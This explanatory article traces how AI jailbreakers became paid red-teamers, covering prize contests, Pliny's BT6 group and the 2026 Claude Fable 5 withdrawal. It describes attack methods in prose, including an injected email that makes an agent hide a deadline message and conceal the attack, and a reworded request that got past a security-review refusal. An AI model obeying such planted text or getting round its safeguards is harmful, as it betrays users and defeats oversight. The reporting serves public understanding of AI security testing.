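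In March 2025 Pangea, a startup that sold protection for AI systems, launched a contest with $10,000 in prizes. Players had to talk a chatbot into revealing secret phrases in three virtual rooms, each better guarded than the last, and scored higher for using fewer words. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) counts hundreds of participants from more than 80 countries, while IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) puts the number at over 1,000. The lower figure may leave out people who signed up but hardly played.

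Melo entered the contest to give himself a goal while he learned. He spent the whole month on it and beat every level, and in June he joined Pangea as an AI red team specialist. He later completed all 39 challenges in HackAPrompt's second competition. Although he thinks plain-language attacks have opened hacking to more people, he told IT Brew that trained hackers still have an advantage because they know what damage a successful attack could do. This may help explain why a security company wanted him. A contest can show that someone knows how to make a chatbot misbehave, but a customer also needs to know which failures matter.

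On 16 September 2025, the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Pangea, about three months after Melo started there. CrowdStrike (2025) gave no price. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Expand AI Security Portfolio With Deal To Acquire Pangea* (2025) repeats a figure of $260 million from The Wall Street Journal. It is unclear whether Melo, as a recent employee, gained anything from the sale. According to SecurityWeek, he is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike.

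Taking a job seems to have made more of Melo's work public. His earlier testing was mostly for clients, who had little reason to let him publicize their weaknesses. After the contest, he explained in a report how he had won, and Pangea based a research report on the nearly 330,000 prompts that players had submitted. Within a few months of joining, he told reporters about a way attackers could mislead AI tools that check code for malware.

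The reason is probably commercial. Melo's employers sell defences for AI systems that other companies build, so a public attack on one of those systems is good advertising. Melo said the chatbot in the contest ran on Meta's Llama models. When IT Brew asked Meta about the findings, the company pointed to protections it already offered. Pangea got publicity from a weakness that Meta had to answer for. But when a lab hires somebody to attack its own model, whatever the tester publishes counts against the lab.

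This arrangement has its own bias, because a company that sells protection gains when customers think the danger is large and its product works. When CrowdStrike announced the purchase, it claimed that Pangea could stop attacks with "up to 99% efficacy", a number from internal tests. Melo would best show his independence by publishing an attack that gets past CrowdStrike's own product. An attack on another company's chatbot would be weaker evidence, since his employer would want him to find one.

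Melo supports coordinated disclosure, and told SecurityWeek that selling a flaw on the dark web would make no sense to him because he would risk his career and integrity for quick money. According to the same article, he has disclosed existing jailbreaks to help make AI systems harder to attack. His employer also publishes findings, and in July 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions to the list of prompt injection techniques that its AI security researchers maintain. The list is useful to people who defend AI systems, but because it is a team's work, it does not show how much of what Melo finds becomes public.

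It is hard to accuse Melo of selling out in the usual sense, because he had no free collection to abandon and was already a paid hacker when he took up AI. The other contestants may have more reason to complain, since their failed and successful attempts went into a report that promoted Pangea, and probably few of them received much in return.

### What the work pays and what it costs

The prizes in these careers are public, and the contests show what a company can get for that money. The salaries have not been made public. Albert did not mention pay in his announcement, and it did not come up in the interviews in which Melo described his move to Pangea.

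Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four entrants who beat all eight levels in February 2025. It estimated that the 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours in total, so the prize money averaged roughly $15 an hour. Including everyone who tried, the total was more than 10,000 hours and the average was $5.50 an hour or less. All but four of the 339 won nothing. No prize was on offer on the first day, and Anthropic announced the money two days later.

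The company had done even better in an earlier test, in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of the same filters. None found a universal jailbreak, which would have earned up to $15,000. Pangea's $10,000 comes to about three cents per prompt it received.

These averages are a little unfair to the organisers, because many people entered for fun or to learn and would not have thought of the time as work. Melo told SecurityWeek that he wanted a goal to guide his learning, and he also got a new job. But a vendor that can get thousands of hours of testing this cheaply has less reason to hire permanent staff, and a skilled tester who needs a steady income can't rely on winning prizes.

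A job also gives the tester permission to attack the model. In 2023 a hobbyist who kept attacking ChatGPT could lose their account, even while OpenAI was praising people for pushing its limits. An employee or contractor who attacks the same model at the company's request doesn't run that risk, which may matter nearly as much as the pay to someone who does this every day.

The work can be hard on the people who do it. Melo told SecurityWeek that he is obsessive and doesn't usually stop once he starts something. Albert said in April 2023 that running the site had become more stressful as it grew, partly because he had to think about the ethics of what he was sharing. He said he had to remind himself that he had started it for fun.

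Testers also have to read what a successful attack produces. Albert's standard questions included how to kill the most people with one dollar, and he had to check that the model had really answered. Working full-time at getting a model to say cruel or dangerous things, and reading the replies closely enough to judge them, could plausibly wear a person down. A hobbyist can drop an upsetting subject, but a paid tester may not be able to if the payer sets the targets. Anyone taking such a job would do well to ask whether they can refuse a subject, as well as what they will be allowed to publish.

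### The people who did not get hired

HackAPrompt calls AI red teaming "the next big career in Generative AI" and uses Tagliabue's story as evidence. But his success doesn't show how likely a newcomer is to find paid work. Of the 13,960 people who tried Anthropic's filters in February 2025, about 2% passed even one of the eight levels, and only four entries passed them all. Tagliabue and Melo are known because they won. People who spent as long on the same contests and found no paid work rarely give interviews, and companies that sell training have no reason to feature them on their home pages.

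Three careers also can't show how often paid jailbreakers withdraw from public view. Albert, Tagliabue and Melo are easy to follow because each has kept some public presence. A tester who signed a strict secrecy agreement and left Discord would be much harder to find, so the known cases probably make paid work look more open than it is. Researchers could get a better estimate by following a whole group from the start, such as the 339 people who passed at least one of Anthropic's levels, and asking each of them a few years later who pays them and what they have published since.

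## Prize competitions as a way into the work

Tagliabue and Melo both reached paid work through contests, and some of the companies that run contests now use them to recruit. The best-documented example is the Arena, a website where people win money by attacking AI models. Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, launched it in September 2024. The company also tests models for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and hires some of its testers from the contestants.

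### From sign-up to secrecy agreement

The rules vary from one contest to the next, but someone who goes from amateur to contractor on the Arena takes roughly these steps:

1. The person signs up. Entrants must be at least 18 and live outside a few excluded countries, according to Gray Swan, but they don't need any qualifications.
2. They attack models whose names the site hides. In the first contest, the site also shuffled the order of the models for each person, as *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship* explains.
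3. They submit an attack that seems to have worked. In a large contest in spring 2025, AI judges gave a quick verdict, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at a government institute.
4. A successful attack, or "break", counts towards a public leaderboard and may earn money. In 2025 Gray Swan offered $300 to the first person to break a model on every target in a week's batch, and $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to score. It also paid for cases where a model refused a harmless request.
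5. Gray Swan invites strong performers to test models for its clients. In 2025 it promised the top ten a fast track to interviews, either with itself or with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.
6. Gray Swan vets the new tester, who signs an NDA and starts work in a private arena.

The last step most affects what the tester can publish, because an NDA may set no deadline for disclosure. Under the 2025 rules, contestants only had to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the event, which is similar to coordinated disclosure with a short deadline.

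The private arenas also hold more dangerous material. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that every model on the public site has safeguards, while the private arenas sometimes use models without them. A conversation with an unprotected model may contain the harmful answer itself, which is a fair reason for secrecy.

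### The Arena from 2024 to 2026

Gray Swan planned from the start to use its jailbreaking contest for recruitment. *Presenting the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Gray Swan, 2024) offered $40,000 in bounties and priority consideration for jobs and internships to winners. The contest began on 7 September 2024, and by Gray Swan's count (2024) 631 people made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. Fredrikson told Kahn that contestants jailbroke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

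The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who, according to Fredrikson, happened to be good at it. Another contestant, Ayla Croft, competed through power cuts in Puerto Rico and wrote about it in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*. Less than a year later, Croft co-authored the paper on Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, had a more typical start. According to the Forbes profile *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, Bettridge was never fully in favour of AI, found the models' failures funny, and entered more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year.

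Gray Swan (2025) reported in June that it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from the Arena, and had paid out over $370,000. It was then launching Proving Ground, weekly challenges that build a public record of each participant's results. It later announced that it had connected "dozens" of participants to contracts and jobs. These are the company's own figures, and it wants more people to enter. The "dozens" figure also doesn't distinguish a week's contract from a permanent job. Several dozen paid engagements would be few compared with the roughly 15,000 people on the Arena's Discord server.

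Gray Swan relaunched the site on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest, which had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, another model developer. The new Arena has beginners' challenges between the big contests, training certificates that participants can show to employers, and a formal route into paid testing for top performers. In 2025 Gray Swan had advertised Proving Ground as neither a course nor a certification, so it evidently now thinks a good score is no longer enough to prepare a newcomer or persuade an employer.

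The contests have also moved from jailbreaks to prompt injection. The $300,000 contest was about injection against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as answering email or changing code. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six earlier rounds of injection contests on the Arena between late 2025 and August 2026. One reason for the change is that injection works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the spring 2025 contest, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

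### What one contest published and what it withheld

The first of those injection contests shows how much of the contestants' work becomes public. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which ran for three weeks in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent did an ordinary task that involved reading material an attacker could have tampered with. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The contestant controlled the text of a marketing email and had to use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

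For most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the agent's reply revealed the attack. The second test matters because most users read only the final reply and would not notice an attack that it didn't reveal.

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Contestants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attackers' success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

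Anthropic proposed the contest, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which all had models in the ranking, co-wrote the paper. This probably did not bias the result towards Anthropic, because contestants could not see which model they were attacking, and Claude models had also been the most robust in the spring. The percentages are still a poor guide to everyday risk, because contestants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not.

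A few people did a disproportionate share of the useful work. The researchers found five main families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of them a single contestant had written every attack. The largest family had 63 submissions and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company could learn a lot from this about whom to hire, and would be unlikely to learn it from CVs.

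The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models rarely worked on the strongest. A successful attack on the best-protected model is therefore the most valuable to a vendor and the most dangerous to publish.

Dziemian and colleagues published the test environments, a list of 27 general strategies with a few examples, and 95 complete attacks. All 95 had worked on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but none worked on the closed commercial models. These attacks, about 1% of those that succeeded, were chosen to be the least useful against the products most people use. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. The full data went to the UK AI Security Institute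 and its American counterpart, CAISI. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI wrote that it would use the data to improve its security measurements.

Other researchers can run their own attacks in the published environments and ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set, but they cannot check the transfer results themselves. Zou and colleagues made a similar choice after the spring contest. They selected 4,700 attacks for a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and planned to keep it as a private leaderboard so that developers could not train for the test and criminals could not use the attacks. Both reasons are good, but they become weaker as models go out of use. Gray Swan could set a date for releasing old attacks that no longer work on current products.

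### HackAPrompt and the track that had to be open

HackAPrompt shows that a contest can publish much more. Sander Schulhoff's company Learn Prompting, which teaches people to use language models, organised it in 2023. According to Learn Prompting, Schulhoff had heard about prompt injection the year before from Riley Goodside, an engineer who was drawing public attention to it. The contest therefore grew partly out of knowledge that Goodside had shared for free.

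About 2,800 people from more than 50 countries entered and wrote over 600,000 prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), which Tagliabue co-wrote, describes the ten challenges they worked through. Each gave a model a routine job, such as translating a sentence into Spanish or inventing a film title, and left a gap for the contestant to fill with text that would derail it. Contestants could choose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google. The organisers released the prompts as a dataset, with a datasheet explaining how they had collected it. Publishing was fairly easy in this case, because a prompt that spoils a translation does little harm even if misused.

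The second contest, in 2025, had $100,000 in prizes and harder targets, including AI agents. Its sponsors included OpenAI and Pangea, the startup that had hired Melo. Pliny, the founder of BASI, collaborated on one track on condition that the data be open, which BASI usually requires of its partners.

The organisers appear to have kept their promise. HackAPrompt announces on its home page that it has open-sourced all submissions from the Pliny track, and invites visitors to explore them alongside a comparison of how seven models performed. The announcement covers only this track, so it doesn't show that the whole contest was equally open.

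AI companies helped fund both the Pliny track and Gray Swan's injection contest, but the two released very different amounts of material to the public. At least part of the difference came from the terms. The organisers wanted Pliny's audience, so Pliny could refuse to take part unless they published the material. An ordinary contestant without that leverage can only accept the rules or stay away.

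### What the prizes buy

Like Anthropic's prizes, the Arena's look much smaller once one divides them among the people who entered.

| Arena contest | Entrants | Prize pool | Average per entrant | Average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | $63 | 40 cents |
| Spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | $171,800 | about $86 | about 10 cents |
| Late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | $86 | 15 cents |

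Most entrants would have received less than the average, because the prizes favoured people with the most or the fastest breaks. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* posting, for a job testing how its models could help hackers, offers $198,000 to $320,000 a year plus equity. Even the bottom of that range is more than the whole prize pool for spring 2025, when contestants made 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of them successful. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an employee also designs tests, writes software and advises other teams.

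On its sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan offers developers attacks that nobody has published yet and findings they can cite in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A developer can therefore use contestants' work to repair a model and to show customers and regulators that outsiders have tested it.

Gray Swan also benefits from the competitions. It sells Shade, a program that automatically attacks customers' AI systems, and Cygnal, which blocks attacks. The company advertises that its testing is based on attacks discovered by more than 23,000 people, and says it trained Cygnal on attacks that reliably work against the latest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with test results for dozens of models, lists a total of over $1 million in prizes since 2024, for 8.5 million conversations. Investors put $40 million into the company in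 a single funding round, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

Most owners of the testing companies did not come from the jailbreak forums. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan. One of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a potential conflict of interest because Gray Swan ranks OpenAI's models against its rivals'. Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is another startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired to test their models. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was not a forum jailbreaker either.

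The contests fit the complaint that a few people profit from knowledge a community produced, though they are fairer than copying messages from a Discord server because contestants choose to enter and know who will receive their attacks. Still, someone who writes an attack that works on nine models has probably given Gray Swan and its clients something worth far more than the prize. A share of later sales, or even a named credit in the system card, would be a better reward.

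The contests also give the public more systematic information than the screenshots hobbyists were posting in 2023. Anyone can look up on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often contestants broke a given model, though they can't see the attacks. In the challenge that ended on 27 November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.3% for one of OpenAI's models to 11.4% for one of Nvidia's.

### Whether newcomers can still get in

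Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to red team the leading models. Attacking an agent means setting up a test environment and planting text where the agent will find it, which takes more technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer. The Discord server has not shrunk, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep members interested. Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

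Gray Swan has a commercial reason to believe this, since it needs a steady supply of contestants. The recent numbers support it to some extent. The November 2026 challenge drew 4,508 people by Gray Swan's count, almost ten times as many as the injection contest a year earlier, and 1,179 of the 4,508, about a quarter, managed at least one break. The two contests were not equally difficult, so the growth doesn't prove that Fredrikson is wrong about the supply of skilled testers, but many people are still willing to try.

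Other companies also make it easy to start. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 contest in August, promising that "anyone who can type can play". Microsoft is instead building an alliance of outside testers through universities, researchers and regional experts, according to Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). That could bring in people with unusual knowledge of a language or region, but it seems less likely to reach a lawyer who is good at arguing with chatbots.

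Permanent jobs are harder to get. In its posting, OpenAI asks for substantial depth in either cybersecurity or evaluating AI models, working knowledge of the other, and the ability to write code. It does not ask for a degree or mention contest results. Melo, who was already a penetration tester, would have had a much better chance than the Melbourne lawyer. This is one posting for a specialised cybersecurity role, and other teams may want different skills. But it suggests that a good contest record alone is more likely to lead to contract work than to a staff job at a lab.

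AI models are also taking over some of the attacking. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections in its other models, a job people had long done by hand. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, explains that OpenAI set GPT-Red against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that got through and the defenders for stopping them, so each side had to keep improving. OpenAI used the results to strengthen GPT-5.6 and decided GPT-Red was too dangerous to release.

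GPT-Red can presumably try far more attacks than 464 contestants could in three weeks, though even fewer of its attacks are public. The people most at risk of losing work are those who mainly repeat known tricks with small changes. It is less clear that GPT-Red can replace the few who invent new ones. OpenAI's team said GPT-Red had found a class of attack they had never seen before, which they called a "fake chain of thought". But four months earlier, a paper by Dziemian and colleagues, whose authors included OpenAI employees, had used the same name for the most successful of the 27 strategies that human contestants had tried. The two attacks may differ in detail, but if they are the same, amateurs competing for a share of $40,000 found it first.

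## Pliny the Liberator and the BT6 group

Pliny the Liberator, the best-known jailbreaker, took paid work without joining a company. Pliny, who is anonymous and founded the BASI server on Discord, posts jailbreaks of new models on X and has tested AI systems under contract since at least May 2024. Pliny leads BT6, a group of about 28 hackers who sell this kind of testing to AI developers, other companies and governments. Albert's public collection stopped growing around the time Anthropic hired him, but Pliny kept publishing jailbreaks for at least two years after the first contracts.

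### A pseudonym and a free collection

Pliny, then known as Pliny the Prompter, told VentureBeat in May 2024 that they had never jailbroken anything before language models. The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who sailed towards the eruption of Vesuvius to observe it and rescue friends, and died there.

Pliny became famous for jailbreaking models quickly. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10.30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak at 2.29 p.m. Among other things, it got the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray. In its issue of 8 September 2025, TIME (2025) included Pliny in its annual list of influential people in AI as a "digital jailbreaker".

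Pliny's motives are partly personal. Pliny says that being told something is impossible is a sure way to start an obsession, and that each new jailbreak feels like a victory over a company's researchers and money. Pliny is also motivated by the beliefs that people should have access to everything models can do, and that removing the "chains" now would make a later conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. The second belief is highly speculative, but these aims differ from those of an ordinary security tester, who reports a vulnerability so that the vendor can fix it.

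Pliny publishes many of the prompts in a free collection called Libertas, Latin for "liberty". On the Latent Space podcast in December 2025, Pliny claimed that developers train their models on the collection, and that a signature line from it had turned up in WhatsApp messages unrelated to jailbreaking. If this is right, vendors are getting free training material from a collection that also helps strangers jailbreak their models. Pliny is the only source for the claim, though it fits with Albert's belief in 2023 that OpenAI was using his site.

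Both Pliny and John V, a colleague who joined the interview, had their voices disguised. Anonymity protects someone who may be breaking companies' terms of service every day, but it also makes their income harder to trace. Albert announced his employer under his own name, whereas outsiders know only what Pliny or the clients choose to reveal about Pliny's client work.

### Contracts, a grant and a banned account

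When VentureBeat asked about income in 2024, Pliny mentioned contract work, "including some red teaming", without naming anyone. Pliny said AI developers had been in touch and were "quite impressed", but did not believe that any government or private contractor had tried to buy jailbreaks.

OpenAI has reportedly both hired Pliny for contract work and banned Pliny's account. The ban must have come after the VentureBeat interview, in which Pliny said that no provider had gone further than a warning. The two actions are consistent, because a contract lets a tester attack particular systems for a particular purpose and doesn't cover what the tester does on an ordinary account. Still, a freelancer who needs that account to keep publishing could lose it by annoying the company, even without breaking a contract.

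The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also reportedly gave Pliny a grant. A grant can leave a tester freer than a contract does, because the giver usually doesn't pick the targets or see the results first. Andreessen isn't neutral, since his firm invests in AI companies and he has argued against strict AI regulation. Supporting a jailbreaker who thinks safeguards are futile fits his position. But Pliny was already calling filters "relatively fruitless endeavors" in May 2024, when the only income Pliny mentioned was from contracts, so Pliny probably held that opinion before receiving the grant.

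Pliny told Latent Space that grants and donations were welcome and would go directly to the mission, and that getting rich was never the goal. John V was more critical of investors, arguing that people who owe somebody a return tend to steer the field towards what sells. A grant avoids that problem because nobody expects it back, although the recipient may still want another one.

The money Pliny passed up is better evidence of Pliny's independence. Pliny stayed out of the paid stage of Anthropic's February 2025 contest because Anthropic would not release the data. When OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Pliny posted a jailbreak on X almost at once. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), posting it publicly probably affected Pliny's eligibility for a $500,000 challenge OpenAI was running. Pliny might not have won any of it,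 but somebody working mainly for money would have sent the jailbreak to the judges first.

### What BT6 sells

Pliny and John V began by sharing research, then took on some contracts together. BT6 grew into what the podcast's makers call a "hacker collective", with 28 operators in two cohorts, chosen for skill and integrity. BT6 says on its website that it has 27 active operators with more than 160 years of combined experience and over 4,000 reported vulnerabilities.

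These numbers suggest that BT6's members have experience beyond forum jailbreaking. They average about six years each, longer than ChatGPT has existed, so much of that experience must come from ordinary computer security or older kinds of machine learning. John V named several members on the podcast, including Jason Haddix, a well-known security tester, and Joey Melo, who had won Pangea's contest and taken a job there. Melo's case shows that members can also have an employer, but it is unclear how they divide their findings between BT6 and that employer.

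BT6 tests whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. John V explained that a model becomes more exposed with each connection to something else, such as an email account or a web browser. While a chatbot with no connections might give out forbidden instructions, an assistant with access to email might send the user's private messages to a stranger. The group also offers to check whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whether robots can be jailbroken, and whether a chatbot could manipulate vulnerable people.

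Pliny said on the podcast that the group's contract work is "never about lobotomization or personality of the models". Lobotomization is Pliny's word for training a model to refuse, which Pliny thinks makes it less capable and less creative. The group prefers jobs such as testing whether an agent that knows your grandmother's credit card number could leak it. When members find a hole, they recommend that the client change the surrounding system, for example by limiting what the agent can reach, before retraining the model.

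BT6 would find it hard to follow this rule strictly. It advertises tests of "refusal bypass" and of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and a developer that buys such a test will probably use the results to make its model refuse more. BT6 can choose what it recommends, but it can't control what clients do with their own models. Pliny's wording allows for this, since the group only "tries" to avoid such work and recommends the other kind of fix "first". The rule is better read as a preference about which jobs to take than as a promise about how clients will use the findings.

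### "Open source up until we can't be"

BT6's leaders say the group stands for radical transparency and radical open source. In its notes on the episode, Latent Space puts the principle strictly, writing that BT6 isn't interested if it can't release the data. John V described the principle more loosely in the interview.

A company asks BT6 to test a new AI system under a contract that includes an NDA, which John V paraphrased as "you can't kiss and tell". BT6 replies that it would like to open-source the data, and the company says that it then no longer wants the test. BT6 has to choose between publishing and access to the newest technology. John V said it chooses the technology: "we're open source up until we can't be."

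BT6 therefore asks for openness at the start of a negotiation but is willing to give way if the client insists on secrecy. John V said that the group often pushes for open datasets, and Latent Space reports that its leaders have turned down some corporate jobs, so it doesn't always give way. But John V also complained that everybody wants BT6 to be "their little dirty secret", which suggests that clients often insist. BT6 also promises clients "total discretion" on its website, which seems inconsistent with its radical transparency.

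John V deserves some credit for his candour, since few people who sell testing admit in public that they sign away the right to publish. Many clients would not let anyone test an unreleased model on other terms, and if BT6 refused such work, those clients could hire testers who never ask for open data. Members also learn from testing the newest systems, and can use some of that general knowledge in their public work without breaking a contract.

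The public still gets very little from a secret job. BT6 says it has worked with several leading AI labs and with companies whose products serve over a billion people, but it names none of them on its website. Readers therefore can't tell which products the group tested, whether the 4,000 reports concerned AI or ordinary software, or how many of the flaws still exist. Without identifying any client, BT6 could publish how many of its jobs allowed publication and how many did not. That would show how often it keeps to the principle when it negotiates with clients.

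Pliny could insist on open data from HackAPrompt because it wanted Pliny's audience. A lab that wants a private test doesn't need that audience, and it controls access to the model. The difference in openness between Pliny's contests and BT6's contracts probably reflects bargaining power more than a change in beliefs.

### Recklessness and "security theater"

The phrase "security theater", which people often connect with Pliny, came from one of the podcast's hosts, who compared AI safeguards to airport pat-downs. The host suggested that such searches are done for the sake of doing something, whether or not they work. Pliny had just said that connecting guardrails with safety was a waste of time. In Pliny's view, locking down a list of dangerous subjects is decent engineering that helps a lab with publicity and corporate customers but does very little for real-world safety.

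Pliny is right that safeguards fail. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute tests them with most of the leading labs, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that attackers succeeded against every frontier model they tried. But he also found that developers' dedicated work had made attacks significantly harder. This matters because his team looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably produce accurate, harmful help over a long series of questions, as a person building a weapon would need, rather than a single rude answer. Safeguards that were only security theatre would not become steadily harder to break, and even those an expert can break in a few days may still stop most people who would misuse the model.

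It is harder to say whether publishing jailbreaks is reckless. When VentureBeat raised the view that jailbreaking is dangerous or unethical, Pliny replied that offence is the best defence. The GPT-OSS jailbreak is a useful test of that reply. Pliny's announcement listed what the models had produced: "Meth, Molotov, VX, malware." VX is a nerve agent. Anyone could download GPT-OSS and run it on their own computer, so OpenAI could not fix the copies people already had. The usual argument for publishing, that it pushes the vendor to fix the problem, therefore hardly applied.

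The jailbreak probably added little danger, though, because someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI had anticipated this. According to Dataconomy, it had deliberately trained the larger GPT-OSS model to behave as badly as possible in biology and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even then the model did not cross the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its test is still better evidence of low risk than Pliny's slogan.

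John V offered another argument for publishing. Pliny had posted a warning on X about a method of dividing work among AI agents about eleven months before Anthropic reported, in November 2025, that attackers had used the same general method with Claude to help run a hacking campaign. John V thinks this shows that companies react too late. That may be true, but attackers can also read X. The example shows that Pliny noticed the danger early, but not whether a public post was the best way to warn people. A private report to Anthropic and a public statement that the danger existed would have given defenders most of the benefit.

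The case against publishing jailbreaks gets stronger as models improve. In 2024 a GPT-4o jailbreak mostly gave people lyrics and amateur medical opinions. A method that reliably jailbroke a much more capable model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Publishing the full prompt on the first day would then be reckless, even if the safeguards were bound to fail eventually.

### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

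In June 2026 a jailbreak had a consequence that few hobbyists would have expected in 2023. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that the public was already using. The events followed quickly on one another:

- On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It had put the model through 1,000 hours of attacks by its own staff and outsiders and, according to CyberScoop, reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.
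- Within two days, Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5.
- On 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting out every customer. Willison ran a script that kept contacting Fable 5, and it lost access at 9.59 p.m.
- On 15 June, senior Anthropic staff were due to meet the Commerce Department in Washington. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter the same day calling for the government to "Free Fable".
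- On 1 July, Anthropic restored both models.

In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* (2026), the AI security business 0DIN attributes the order to Pliny's announcement. It calls the viral jailbreak the "proximate cause" and argues that it drew enough attention to bring Fable 5 to a regulator's notice.

The other evidence points to a different jailbreak. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of one "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had reviewed a report of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

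Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, so an outside reading of the report is valuable. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations manage reports of security flaws, got a copy of the White House's report from Anthropic but told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. By her account, the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

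Moussouris judged that this was the model "working as intended". Defenders of computer systems need to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. She argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software. Willison (2026) agreed that treating it as a dangerous bypass was absurd.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse security reviews, a differently worded request that got much the same information was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, however harmless the result. If Anthropic only wanted it to refuse help with attacks, repairing code was never forbidden. Either way, Moussouris makes a good case that the report did not justify cutting everyone off. The researchers knew where the flaws were, had to do part of the work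 themselves, and could apparently have got similar help elsewhere.

The government may have had evidence it did not share with Anthropic. Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether national security was really the motive. In an Axios article that Willison discusses, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the problem might come down to attitude, and that officials wanted to feel "safe, secure and happy" instead of dismissed.

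Pliny's post may have influenced officials even if the report described a different jailbreak. Officials who had just seen a famous hacker announce that Fable 5 was broken might have been readier to believe a second claim. 0DIN's summary offers no evidence for this, and the company stood to gain from contrasting one highly publicized exploit with the systematic testing it sells. The safest conclusion is that the formal case rested on the code-repair report, and that nobody outside the government knows how much Pliny's announcement contributed.

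0DIN's test results are more useful than its theory about the cause. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known attacks against three Claude models and found 130 working jailbreaks in Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5. The government withdrew Fable 5 before the test was finished, so 11 is a minimum. If the trend is roughly right, Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to jailbreak, yet customers could still use Opus 4.8 after the withdrawal. The counts don't measure what each model can do once jailbroken, and a more capable model may be more dangerous even with fewer working jailbreaks. But all three models had working jailbreaks, so if the existence of one is reason enough to withdraw a model, the government could withdraw any of them.

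After the models returned, Moussouris complained about the safeguards themselves. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, published on 2 July, she described "trigger-happy guardrails" that turned away defenders and wasted computing power. She and Pliny both think that refusals do harm, but Moussouris wants security professionals to have the best tools, while Pliny wants everyone to have an unrestricted model.

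### The jailbreak Pliny kept back

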